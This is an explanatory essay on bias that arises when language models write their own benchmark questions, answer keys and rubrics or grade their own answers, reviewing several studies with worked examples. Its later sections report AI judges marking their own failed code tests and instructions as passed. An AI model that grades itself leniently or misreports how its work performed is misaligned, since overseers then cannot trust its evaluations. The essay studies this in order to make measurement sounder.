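# Keeping evaluation criteria exogenous when AI models help write their own tests

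## What it means for a test to be independent of the model it tests

Language models now write some of the tests that developers and researchers use to measure language models, and sometimes a model takes a test it wrote itself. Suppose a model writes 100 questions and an answer key, and 10 of the answers in the key are wrong. When the model takes the test, it answers the other 90 questions correctly, but on these 10 it repeats its original mistake 8 times and makes a new mistake twice. It scores 98 with only 90 correct answers, because 8 of its mistakes match the key. A rival model also answers 90 questions correctly, including all 10 that the first model got wrong. It scores only 80, because its correct answers to those 10 don't match the key.

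Two equally good models thus finish 18 points apart. The numbers are invented, but the mechanism is real. *Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of model-written tests, describes how a model earns credit for a mistake if it makes the same one when writing the answers and when taking the test.

*Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as one or more datasets paired with a metric, which a research community adopts as a common way to compare methods. The answer key is the list of answers that count as correct. Many tasks, such as drafting a legal memo, have no single correct answer, so the test writer instead supplies a rubric, which is a list of separate, often weighted criteria for checking each answer. The judge is the model or person that applies these criteria and gives the grade. When a developer trains a model to get higher grades,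 the grade becomes a reward. The candidate is the model under test, and the author is the model or person that wrote an item, key or rubric. A model family consists of models from one developer or lineage that share training data, methods or outputs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4 belong to the same family, and a test written by one may suit the other.

### Exogenous and endogenous criteria

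Economists call an explanatory variable exogenous when it is unrelated to the error term, which represents the unmeasured factors that affect the outcome. Otherwise, it is endogenous. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether small classes raise marks, but head teachers place struggling pupils in the small classes. Class size is then endogenous, so small classes will look worse than they are, and data from more schools will not fix this. If a lottery assigned the pupils, class size would be exogenous, and the researcher could estimate its effect by comparing marks in small and large classes.

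An exogenous criterion is a question, answer key, rubric, grade or selection rule whose errors do not depend on the model being tested. An endogenous criterion is one that the model being tested, or a related model, helped produce, so its errors can be linked to the tested model's own.

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement in psychology, treats a score as a true score plus error, the form in which Lumen Learning's *What Diminishes Reliability, Validity, And Power?* presents it. For the present problem it helps to split the error in two. For candidate i:

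score(i) = quality(i) + bias(i) + noise(i)

Noise is random variation in the questions and grading, and it shrinks as the test gets longer, while bias is systematic and stays the same size. If whoever wrote the 100 questions writes 10,000 more in the same way, the score becomes more precise but remains just as biased. A criterion is endogenous when the bias it adds to the score depends on which model is being tested.

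To compare two candidates, subtract one score from the other:

score(A) − score(C) = [quality(A) − quality(C)] + [bias(A) − bias(C)] + [noise(A) − noise(C)]

If misprints make five questions unanswerable, every model loses the same five points and the ranking stays the same. The misprints only affect absolute claims, such as "this model can do 80% of the job". Wrong answers in an exogenous key take more points from a strong model than from a weak one, because the strong model has more right answers to lose. This narrows the gaps between models but does not, on average, reverse them.

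An error specific to one candidate does not cancel. Suppose three model families take a test of which family A wrote 70% of the items, family B 30% and family C none, and suppose each gains 0.10 on its own items, on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaged over the whole test, A gains 0.07, B gains 0.03 and C gains nothing. With true qualities fairly close together and no noise, this is enough to turn the ranking upside down:

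| Family | Share of items written | True quality | Gain from own items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| B | 30% | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.75 |
| C | 0% | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

A overtakes C whenever C's true lead is smaller than 0.07. Mixing authors can reduce the problem but does not remove it. If each of the three families wrote a third of the items and gained equally from them, the gains would cancel, but there is no particular reason to expect equal gains. A model from a fourth family would also be at a disadvantage to all three.

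Independence also differs from accuracy. A review of AI in dental imaging, *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, separates the two for medical reference standards, the results against which researchers check a diagnostic test. A specialist who reads a three-dimensional scan without seeing the ordinary X-ray provides an independent reference for that X-ray, but such scans detect only 89 to 91% of the disease that tissue samples confirm. Similarly, an answer key can be exogenous even if its human author was careless. A nearly perfect key from the candidate is still endogenous, though the candidate has little to gain from it because it contains few errors.

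### Where a model can enter

A candidate or its relatives can influence a score at five points:

1. Writing items. An author chooses topics and phrasing, and may choose what it handles well. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this in machine translation. When a model wrote a text together with its translation, the texts came out easier to translate than when the model wrote the text alone.
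2. Writing keys. A mistake in the key counts as a correct answer for any model that repeats it.
3. Writing rubrics. A model that habitually ends its answers with a list of caveats may put "mentions caveats" in the rubric, and then collect the point every time.
4. Grading. A judge may give its own outputs more than their quality warrants, a tendency known as self-preference.
5. Deciding which items or model versions to keep. Wohnig and colleagues imagine two models, A and B, that each solve half of all tasks. An organiser who keeps only the tasks that A solves and B fails will report 100% for A and zero for B.

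Selection can also work against a model. According to Wohnig and colleagues, the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This puts those five at a disadvantage and makes any new model look better by comparison, even though none of the five wrote any of the questions.

A model can influence a test both by writing it and by grading the results, and these influences can add up. Xu and colleagues had three models each write translation tests and grade the results, and on average each model ranked itself first.

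### Why developers let models write tests

Human-written tests have become expensive for how short a time they stay useful. According to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark of realistic job tasks, took the work of hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars. Xu and colleagues note that models saturate benchmarks within months, so the top scores cluster near the maximum and the test stops separating good models from better ones. For languages with little labelled data, a new human-written test may not be feasible. Yuan and colleagues add that tests customised to particular uses are in demand, and that it is difficult to find people who can write questions hard enough for models that match or surpass them.

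del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), in *Self-building benchmarks*, a working paper from the Brookings Institution, show how much of the work a model can take over. They wanted to measure what models can do in office jobs, with a test that researchers could update cheaply. They started from 2,058 core tasks in 123 business, computing and management occupations, taken from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the tools and materials that each task requires and judged whether a remote, practical exam was feasible. The researchers kept the 149 tasks that a model could do with text and data alone.

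Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 then each tried to write an exam for every task. For each exam, a single model wrote the overview, the candidate's instructions, materials such as invented data files, the submission format, the answer key and a Python scoring script. It also checked whether the exam made sense. The script then had to give the answer key a score of at least 99%. This last check catches contradictions between the key and the script, but not a mistake the model made in both.

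Claude produced 123 valid exams, Gemini 116 and o3 only 24. One of o3's rejected exams was meant to test whether a programmer can correct errors in a program, but candidates had to report whether their own program passed. The researchers had developed the procedure with Claude, and they think this probably helped Claude's success rate.

Thirteen models took the exams. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest median score, 79.4 out of 100, followed by o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 at 77.6 each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also wrote 47% of the valid exams, while o3 wrote 9%, and del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler remark that the model that wrote the most exams was expected to score highest. If the 1.8-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 were a difference in means (medians can't be combined this simply), a gain of about 5 points for each model on its own exams would be enough to explain it.

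For 13 tasks all three authors produced a valid exam, which allows a direct comparison of mean scores:

| Author of the exam | Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score | o3's score | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53.8 | 55.6 | 43.4 |
| o3 | 26.2 | 43.4 | 20.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5 | 67.5 | 63.2 |

The researchers conclude that models favour themselves to a limited extent. All three models did best on Gemini's exams, which were evidently easier, so comparing each model with the average of its two rivals on the same exams is more useful than comparing raw scores. o3 led that average by 20 points on its own exams and by 3 on the others' exams. Claude led by 4 on its own and by 1 on the others', and Gemini trailed by 7 on its own and by 13 on the others'. Each model therefore did relatively better on its own exams, but with 13 tasks only o3's advantage looks like more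 than chance, and even that is uncertain.

Claude's judgements about tools and feasibility also determined the 149 tasks for all three authors. If those judgements favoured tasks that suit Claude, they did so in every row of this table, so the table cannot reveal their influence. The researchers warn of "a self-referential evaluation system disconnected from real-world performance", and say the benchmark still needs validation against human performance.

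### Older names for the problem

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with hiring tests. They use "criterion" to mean the standard for judging a test, such as a supervisor's ratings of the people the test selected. Cohen and Swerdlik's *Psychological Testing and Assessment* defines criterion contamination as basing the criterion measure, in whole or in part, on the predictor, which here is the hiring test. If a supervisor has seen the test scores and rates people accordingly, the test will look excellent.

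The National Research Council's *Performance Assessment for the Workplace* (1991) uses "contamination" more widely, for any influence on the criterion that is unrelated to the job. Drawing on Brogden and Taylor's 1950 paper, *The theory and classification of criterion bias*, it treats contamination as most serious when the irrelevant influence is correlated with the predictor. It gives particular weight to contamination that makes one predictor look better and another worse. This is the candidate-specific bias of the 70/30 example, with hiring tests in place of models.

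In medicine, a study has incorporation bias when the test being evaluated helps determine the standard it is judged against. Worster and Carpenter (2008), in *Incorporation bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, discuss a study of whether X-rays and CT scans can detect a blocked or broken brain shunt in children. The study used the neurosurgeon's decision to operate as its reference standard. But the surgeons had looked at the scans before deciding, so the scans influenced the standard and the study overestimated their accuracy.

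An imperfect standard makes a test look worse than it is when the two err independently, and better than it is when their errors are correlated (Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, 2013). Both effects occur in the case of the 100 questions, where the faulty key lowered the rival's score by 10 points and raised the author's by 8.

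Worster and Carpenter conclude from the shunt study that incorporation bias matters when the results are excellent. That study found the scans to be rather poor at detecting malfunction, and the finding stands because the bias could only have made the scans look better. By the same reasoning, Gemini's last place on its own exams is better evidence about those 13 tasks than o3's first place on o3's.

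### How this differs from data contamination

AI researchers use "contamination" differently, to mean test items leaking into training data. A model can then recite an answer it could not have worked out. Wohnig and colleagues cite an audit in which GPT-4 guessed hidden answers from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark, 57% of the time, well above chance.

Leakage also favours some candidates over others, but it occurs when the test influences the model, whereas a criterion is endogenous when the model influences the test. Fresh, secret questions are the usual remedy for leakage, but they do not prevent endogeneity if the candidate writes them, because a model can gain from its own exam even if the exam was written after its training ended.

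The two problems can also hide each other. Yuan and colleagues measured each model's advantage on its own test relative to its results on human-written benchmarks, and some models appeared to do worse on model-written tests in general. The researchers traced this to leakage of the human-written questions into those models' training data, which inflated the baseline.

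## Test questions and answer keys written by a model under test

### How much a model gains on its own test

A high score on a self-written test proves little, because the test may simply be easy. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

relative performance = model's score ÷ average score of the reference models

A model's self-bias is its relative performance on its own test minus its relative performance on a human-written test of the same subject. Relative performance is the model's score divided by the average score of the reference models. Suppose a model scores 66% on the human-written test, where the reference models average 60%, and 84% on its own test, where they average 70%. Its relative performance rises from 1.10 to 1.20, so its self-bias is 0.10, which is equivalent to 7 percentage points on its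 own test.

Yuan's team had seven models write tests: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen-Plus, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B. All seven took every test and served as the reference models. The team used MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, as the human-written comparison. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. These figures are, if anything, slightly low, because the model that wrote the test is also one of the reference models, and whatever it gains raises the average that its score is divided by.

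### Why wrong keys matter most

Wrong keys, familiar topics and a familiar style of wording could each produce this gain. The team ran a separate experiment for each, changing one feature of the test at a time:

| Source of the gain | What the model under test contributed | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | Answers to human-written questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
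| Question domain | Questions, which another model then reworded and answered | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Language style | A paraphrase of human-written questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Sum of the three | | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias measured directly | | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Wrong keys account for 67% of the sum of the three effects in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. That sum is larger than the self-bias it is supposed to explain, so the effects evidently overlap and the percentages are only a rough guide. It is much clearer that wrong keys have the largest effect, since they contribute several times as much as either of the other two.

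The domain experiment called for people to reword and answer the questions, but there were too many settings for that to be practical, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. Two of the seven models are also from OpenAI. If they share some of o3-mini's mistakes, part of their "domain" gain comes from errors in the answer key that match their own. The wrong-key experiment avoids this problem because MATH and MMLU-Pro already come with human answers.

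A model that writes its own answer key gets credit for repeating a mistake, because scoring only checks whether its answer matches the key. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 70% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. If it writes the key and later takes the test, the two answers match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. In general, the probability of a match is the sum of p(y)² over all possible answers y, where p(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y. This probability doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer matches its own key every time.

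Yuan and his co-authors prove that models in a group, on average, match their own keys at least as often as they match a key from a randomly chosen member of the group. The gap grows as the models' answers differ more, and it vanishes only if all of them answer with the same probabilities. A single model can still lower its score by writing its own key, because only consistent mistakes inflate a score. The model in the example would score 70% against a key that is always right, but scores only 58% against its own.

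The answer keys contained many mistakes that the models could repeat when they took the tests. When o3-mini checked the mathematics keys, it judged 88% of the answers correct on average, ranging from 82% for Qwen-Plus to 93% for QwQ-32B. These models are old, and current ones would make fewer errors on the same questions. But developers also want current models to write harder questions, and a key is most likely to be wrong when the question is at the limit of what the model that wrote it can do.

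### Diluting the bias with several authors

*Silencer* is also the name of the team's remedy, which uses several models as authors and has four steps:

1. Pool the attributes. Each model lists the features that questions should vary in, such as topic or number of reasoning steps. Every model then sees all the lists and merges the good entries into one, so that its questions no longer follow its own list alone.
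2. Paraphrase across models. A randomly chosen model from the group rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. Calibrate the labels. All the models answer the question and give their reasons. The original author reads these answers and settles on a final key.
4. Weight the tests. All models take all the tests. The procedure starts with equal weights and computes each model's weighted average score. It then checks how well the scores on each single test correlate with these averages, gives more weight to tests that correlate well, and repeats until the weights stop changing. The final benchmark draws questions from each test in proportion to its weight.

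In mathematics, the first three steps together reduced self-bias only from 0.121 to 0.100. (The starting value differs from 0.103 because the team drew new combinations of authors and reference models for this experiment.) Mixing the authors' tests in equal parts reduced it to 0.022, and the weights reduced it further to 0.014. Most of the improvement therefore came from the simplest measure, having more authors. Self-bias was 0.031 with an equal mix of three authors and 0.008 with an equal mix of seven. Writing more questions did not help, as one would expect of a bias that does not average out. The self-bias of the equal mix stayed at about 0.021 with 50, 100 or 200 questions per subtask.

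To see whether the tests had become more useful, the team correlated the reference models' scores on the generated tests with their scores on human-written ones. Across three subjects and two question-generation methods, the full procedure raised the correlation from 0.655 to 0.833 and cut average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The procedure uses about 30% more tokens.

That is a large improvement for the effort involved, but self-bias can average near zero because one author's gain cancels another's loss. The weights also reward agreement with the mixture, which contains each author's own test, so an error that most of the authors share will look like reliability. Calibration can miss shared errors too, because when six other models make the same mistake as an author, their answers don't reveal it. Calibration raised the accuracy of the keys only from 0.877 to 0.892.

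### Writing and grading translation tests

Unlike mathematics, translation has no answers that a program can compare, and a model can gain from writing the test texts even without an answer key. Xu and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write 200 texts per language direction, and all three models translated them. Most of the results are for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages for which models have had comparatively little training text.

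For every text, the translations get a rank from 1 (best) to 3. The measure of self-bias is

bias = the model's average rank on its own benchmark − its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks

A negative number means the model places itself higher than its peers place it. The team measured this for writing alone, for grading alone and for both together. For writing alone, the team graded the results with MetricX-QE, an automatic metric that needs no reference translation. For grading alone, the models judged translations of human-written texts from the existing FLORES-200 collection.

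| What the model did | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Graded the translations | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Both | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

All three models ranked themselves first when they both wrote and graded, but only Claude came last on both of the other benchmarks. The paper concludes that the biases from writing and grading compound. The table partly supports this, since all three models showed more bias when they wrote and graded than when they only wrote. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, grading human-written texts produced at least as much bias as writing and grading together, so it is doubtful that writing added anything to their grading bias. These conditions used different texts, and the researchers warn against comparing them directly.

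The measure also overstates how much a model's benchmark favors that model. Suppose three equally good models each write a benchmark that ranks its own writer first and the other two in random order. Each model ranks 1 on its own benchmark and averages 2.5 on the others, a bias of −1.5. On an unbiased benchmark, its average rank would be 2. So only two thirds of the measured bias comes from the model's own benchmark favoring it, and the rest comes from the other benchmarks favoring the models that wrote them. This doesn't affect the finding that three benchmarks produced three different winners, which is the practical problem for anyone choosing a model.

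Two findings by Xu's team may explain why models are better at translating texts they wrote themselves. Each model's texts in Aymara and Bemba resembled one another, even on unrelated topics, more than they resembled the other models' texts, although the prompts asked for varied topics, lengths and styles. Long repetitions of the same words spoiled 22% of Gemini's texts, 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's, and Gemini was somewhat better than the others at turning its own broken texts into clean English.

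To test the explanation, the researchers picked the 50 most repetitive and the 50 most varied texts from each set of 200. With MetricX-QE as the grader, bias was smaller on the varied texts for all three models: it went from −0.240 to −0.170 for Gemini, from −0.296 to −0.195 for GPT-4.1 and from −0.205 to +0.045 for Claude. When the models also did the grading, varied texts reduced the bias for Gemini and Claude but made no significant difference for GPT-4.1. Choosing varied texts is an easy precaution, but it leaves much of the bias in place.

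The researchers also tested better-resourced languages. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no bias exceeded 0.15 in either direction. The researchers attribute this to the models' fluency in English, in which none of them leaves a distinctive pattern. For translation from Chinese, the models gave nearly every translation close to full marks, so the scores could not have revealed a bias. On open-ended chatbot questions, the bias was close to zero for Gemini and Claude in English and Korean, but about −0.2 for GPT-4.1 in English, Korean and Bemba. Low-resource translation is therefore useful for detecting self-bias, but not for estimating its usual size.

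The bias does not hide large differences in quality. When the three models ranked three weaker open models, they agreed on the order. A self-written benchmark may be good enough for a developer who only wants to know whether a small model is far behind the leaders. It fails when the candidates are close in quality, which is usually when people need a benchmark.

### A group of models with almost no home advantage

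Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, found much less. They had 12 models write 35 questions each, in five categories ranging from factual knowledge to practical advice. Every model answered all 420 questions, and every model graded all the answers from 1 to 10, with names hidden and the order shuffled. The ranking excludes the grades that models gave their own answers, leaving 55,440.

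The researchers then compared the grades each model received from its peers on questions it had written with those it received on questions written by other models. On average, models scored 0.039 points higher on their own questions, less than half a percent of the scale. The difference for individual models ranged from +0.41 for Gemini 3 Pro to −0.47 for Grok 4.1 Fast.

These two extremes may reflect the difficulty of the questions more than favouritism. If a model writes easy questions, all the models, including the one that wrote them, will do better on those than on the other questions. Such differences roughly cancel in the average over 12 models, because each model wrote the same number of questions and every model answered all of them. They do not cancel in the figure for a single model, so Grok's may simply reflect that it wrote harder questions.

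The average is therefore the more informative figure, and it may be so small for several reasons. The most important is probably that the models that wrote the questions did not write answer keys. In Yuan's experiments, wrong keys were by far the largest source of self-bias, and domain and style also had small effects (0.006 to 0.025 in relative performance). The comparison also excludes each model's grades for itself, which removes the most direct way for a model to benefit from writing the questions.

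The questions were also generic. Six models independently wrote the same puzzle about five machines making five widgets, and five models asked for the capital of Australia. After merging duplicates and paraphrases, an annotator counted only 346 distinct tasks. A model can hardly have an advantage on a question that its rivals would also have written. Most of the answers were also good. The annotator gave 90% of a sample of 588 a score of 7 or more, which leaves little room for differences between models.

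Any of these could be enough, and the study was not designed to separate them. It suggests that asking the questions gives a model little advantage if the questions are ordinary and others do the grading. It does not show that this holds for difficult, specialised questions with model-written keys, which are mostly what benchmark builders want from models.

### Do wrong answers hurt every model equally?

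Some benchmark builders accept that a model-written key contains errors but argue that these don't matter for comparing models. Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026) argue this in the most detail in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*. Their benchmark has 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers, all written by GPT-5 Mini. Seven models each answered about a tenth of the questions, and three smaller models from different companies graded the responses from 1 to 5 with access to the reference answers. GPT-5 scored highest at 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 at 4.31 and DeepSeek V3.1 at 4.30.

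The researchers' first argument is that errors in the reference answers "affect all models equally and therefore do not distort rankings". Whether this is true depends on who repeats the errors. For questions with right and wrong answers, let w be the share of wrong keys, a the share of correctly keyed questions that a model gets right, and m the share of wrong keys that it matches. Then

score = (1 − w) × a + w × m

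and the wrong keys shift the gap between models A and C by w × (m(A) − m(C)). They affect both equally only if the two models match the wrong keys equally often. In the opening example of the 100 questions, m was 80% for the author and zero for the rival.

GPT-5 leads Claude by 0.17 points, and errors in GPT-5 Mini's reference answers could account for the whole lead if they affected 8.5% of the questions. This is the worst case, in which GPT-5 repeats every wrong answer and loses nothing, while Claude answers correctly and loses two points each time. Nobody has measured how often either model matches GPT-5 Mini's errors, but an error rate of 8.5% is plausible for a model-written key, given that o3-mini found a rate of 12% in Yuan's mathematics tests.

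One of Naser and colleagues' three further arguments is that the question author, the candidates and the judges "share no training pipeline". This is hard to accept because OpenAI made the model that wrote the questions (GPT-5 Mini), one of the candidates (GPT-5), one of the judges (GPT-4.1 Mini) and the model that checked the quality of a sample of the questions (GPT-5.1).

They also point out that GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek all scored at least 4 on 68.8% of the questions, and reason that a wrong reference answer would have given at least one of them a low score. This reasoning holds for errors specific to GPT-5 Mini, but not for misconceptions that all the leading models share.

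Finally, they looked for questions on which all three leading models scored 3 or less, as would happen if the models were right and the reference wrong. Only 1.7% of the questions qualified, and the paper treats this as a bound on the error rate. If the bound were correct, wrong references could explain only about 0.03 of GPT-5's lead of 0.17 under the same worst-case assumptions. But the check misses questions on which GPT-5 repeats GPT-5 Mini's mistake, because GPT-5 then gets a high score, and these are the questions that could distort the ranking.

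GPT-5 may well have been the best of the seven models at engineering, but the benchmark cannot separate its skill from its relationship to the model that wrote the test. Engineers could investigate this with little work by judging the questions on which GPT-5 agreed with the reference answer while Claude and DeepSeek both disagreed. If the engineers sided with GPT-5 on most of them, the objection would be much weaker. The researchers plan to have experts check a sample, which would be useful, though a random sample will contain few of these disputed questions.

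### Questions chosen because a model fails them

A test with sound questions and correct answer keys can still be unfair to a model if somebody chose the questions because the model fails them, as with Humanity's Last Exam.

Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2025), in *AutoBencher*, turned this kind of choice into an automatic search. GPT-4 proposes topics within a subject such as economics and writes 50 questions on each. It has help that the candidates do not have, such as Wikipedia articles for factual questions and Python libraries for mathematics. This keeps the keys fairly accurate, and human checkers found errors in about 5% of them. A candidate model then answers the questions, and GPT-4 sees its accuracy on each topic and proposes harder topics. After eight rounds of five topics, the program picks the topic with the highest value of

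novelty + difficulty + 10 × separation

Difficulty is the best model's error rate, and separation is the spread of the models' accuracies. Novelty is 1 minus the rank correlation between the models' actual accuracies and those predicted from older benchmarks, so a topic counts as novel if it changes the established ranking. Only topics of some importance are eligible, which for factual subjects means a Wikipedia article with at least 500,000 views.

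The search picked out Fordism, the system of mass production named after Henry Ford, as a topic on which models ranked unexpectedly. Gemini Pro fell to 16th place, from an average of 6th on human-written economics tests, while OpenChat-3.5, a small open model, rose from 8th to 2nd. Some of this could have been luck, since a score of around 50% on 50 questions has a standard error of 7 points, and a search over 40 topics will tend to pick up flukes. The program guards against this by writing a larger, fresh set of questions on the chosen topic. But it still selected the topic for its unexpected results, and would have discarded it if Gemini Pro had done as well as expected. The result is therefore good evidence that Gemini Pro was weak on Fordism, which might be useful to its developer, but poor evidence about its ability in economics generally.

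Researchers knew of the problem before language models could write tests. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) took four existing datasets and removed the questions that were easy for a chosen model, the "adversary". They repeated this with 18 adversaries. Stronger adversaries left harder questions. On one dataset, where most models had scored between 80% and 90%, no model exceeded 45% after filtering with the strongest adversary. However, the ranking of the models changed with the choice of adversary, and models built on the same base as the adversary did especially badly. Some of the changes in ranking were probably noise, since scores had bunched between 35% and 45%.

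Their filter also kept a disproportionate number of questions on which human annotators disagreed. Keeping only the questions a model fails also raises the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and a model correctly answers all 50 of these and 90% of the other 950. It will be marked wrong on all 50 faulty questions and on 95 sound ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% in the original set to 34% in the questions kept. A rival model that shares the mistakes of the key's author would have an advantage on about a third of the new test.

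Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, studied 11,990 multiple-choice questions that Ukraine publishes for candidates for appellate judgeships. For many of them, a model can often pick the right option without seeing the question, because the wrong options don't read like real law. Ovcharov showed Claude Haiku 4.5 the options alone, in eight random orders, and dropped every question that it got right five times or more. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Haiku got 20% right from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, still got 52% right from the options alone.

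Haiku scored 20%, below chance, because the filter kept the questions on which Haiku tends to guess wrong, so only the other models' results show whether the filter worked. The filter did remove some weak questions, since most other models could also guess the answers to the questions it rejected. But anyone who had checked the filtered test with Haiku alone would have concluded that it was sound. The experiment tested guessing without the question, so it did not measure how much the filter changed the models' ordinary exam scores.

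Filtering a benchmark can leave the ranking of models largely unchanged. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, cut a pool of 23,250 items to 7,262 by removing those that models could answer with little use of the image and those that had become too easy. Average scores fell by 20 points, but the order of 27 models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation is high partly because the smaller set is a subset of the larger one, and because 27 models of widely varying ability are easier to keep in order than closely matched ones. Still, the top three models kept their places, which is reassuring after such a heavy cut.

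A ranking that is accurate overall can still treat one model family unfairly, and this is difficult to detect afterwards. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese benchmark of medical safety, compares 15 models from the five families that helped filter its questions with three models from other families. It argues that if filtering had given the five families an advantage, all of them should score above the three outside models. But a weak family can benefit from the filter and still score below a strong outside model, and a strong family will score above the outside models even if the filter gave it no advantage.

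## Rubrics and grades from the same model family

The same model often writes a rubric and grades with it, and bias in either role can raise a candidate's score. Most experiments keep the criteria fixed and change the judge, so researchers know much more about biased grading than about biased rubrics.

### How a rubric turns an answer into a score

In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, experts write yes/no criteria and give each one a whole-number weight between −10 and 10. Essential criteria get 8 or more, and criteria that add depth, accuracy or completeness get 4 to 7. Negative weights penalise mistakes. A common score divides the points earned by the total of the positive weights.

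Suppose a tenant asks how to get a deposit back, and two models answer:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the landlord's deadline | +10 | yes | yes |
| Suggests a written demand | +5 | yes | no |
| Mentions free legal advice | +3 | no | yes |
| Cites a law that does not apply | −6 | no | no |
| Score | | 15/18 = 83% | 13/18 = 72% |

The rubric writer could reverse this result by swapping the weights of the two middle criteria or by leaving out the written demand. The second change would give A 77% and B 100%. The judge could also reverse it. If B advises the tenant to "ask again, ideally by email", a generous judge will count that as a written demand and give B full marks. All of these decisions are defensible, so a bias in them is hard to spot.

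Criteria can favour a candidate that did not write them. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which tests marketing ideas, warns that instructions rewarding clarity, brevity and structure will favour models like o3. For *RubricBench* (2026), experts wrote the criteria from the user's instruction without seeing any answers, so they could not tailor the criteria to a particular answer. This precaution would be less effective if a model wrote the criteria, because they may still describe the answer it would have given.

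### Judges that overlook their own failures

To show that a judge is wrong, researchers need to know the right verdict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) therefore uses two benchmarks whose criteria a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". The study also uses 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with 5,685 tests that the code must pass. Twelve models from five families wrote answers, and each then judged all the answers, one criterion at a time.

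The overestimation rate is the share of failed criteria that the judge marks as met. If a program fails 100 tests and the judge passes it on 30 of them, the rate is 30%. A lenient judge will have a high rate for every candidate, so the team divided:

self-preference ratio = overestimation rate for the judge's own outputs ÷ its average rate for models from other families

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and the brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. The table also includes HealthBench, a medical benchmark without a program to check the verdicts.

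| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.03 (1.00–1.06) | 1.54 (1.38–1.73) | 1.16 (1.14–1.17) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.03 (0.95–1.11) | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 1.03 (1.01–1.05) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) | 1.10 (1.08–1.12) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.05 (0.91–1.20) | 1.17 (1.14–1.20) | 0.80 (0.79–0.82) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 (0.98–1.27) | 1.34 (1.30–1.38) | 0.71 (0.69–0.73) |
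| Qwen 3 4B | 1.06 (0.92–1.20) | 2.21 (2.03–2.42) | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) |
| Qwen 3 30B | 1.05 (0.93–1.15) | 1.08 (0.99–1.18) | 1.06 (1.04–1.08) |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) | 1.12 (1.07–1.18) |
| GPT-oss-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) | 1.00 (0.94–1.06) |
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) | 1.54 (1.44–1.64) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 (0.88–1.44) | 1.71 (1.57–1.85) | 0.90 (0.86–0.93) |
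| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) | 0.93 (0.86–1.01) |

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges clearly favoured their own programs. The IFEval results point the same way, but most are too uncertain to be strong evidence. For example, GPT-5 failed only 32 of the IFEval instructions and wrongly passed itself on 7 of them.

The ratio is good for detecting self-preference, but working out how far a score is off requires the underlying counts. GPT-5's ratio of 20 exaggerates the effect on its score. As a judge, GPT-5 passed 38% of the tests it had failed, and Claude Haiku also passed 38% of its own failures. Their ratios differ because GPT-5 passed only 1.9% of the tests that other families' models had failed, while Haiku passed 22%. If GPT-5 had judged its own failures as strictly as those of other families' models, its pass rate would have fallen by about 2 percentage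 points. The same calculation gives 7 points for Llama 4 Maverick, whose ratio is only 1.34, because Maverick failed many more tests.

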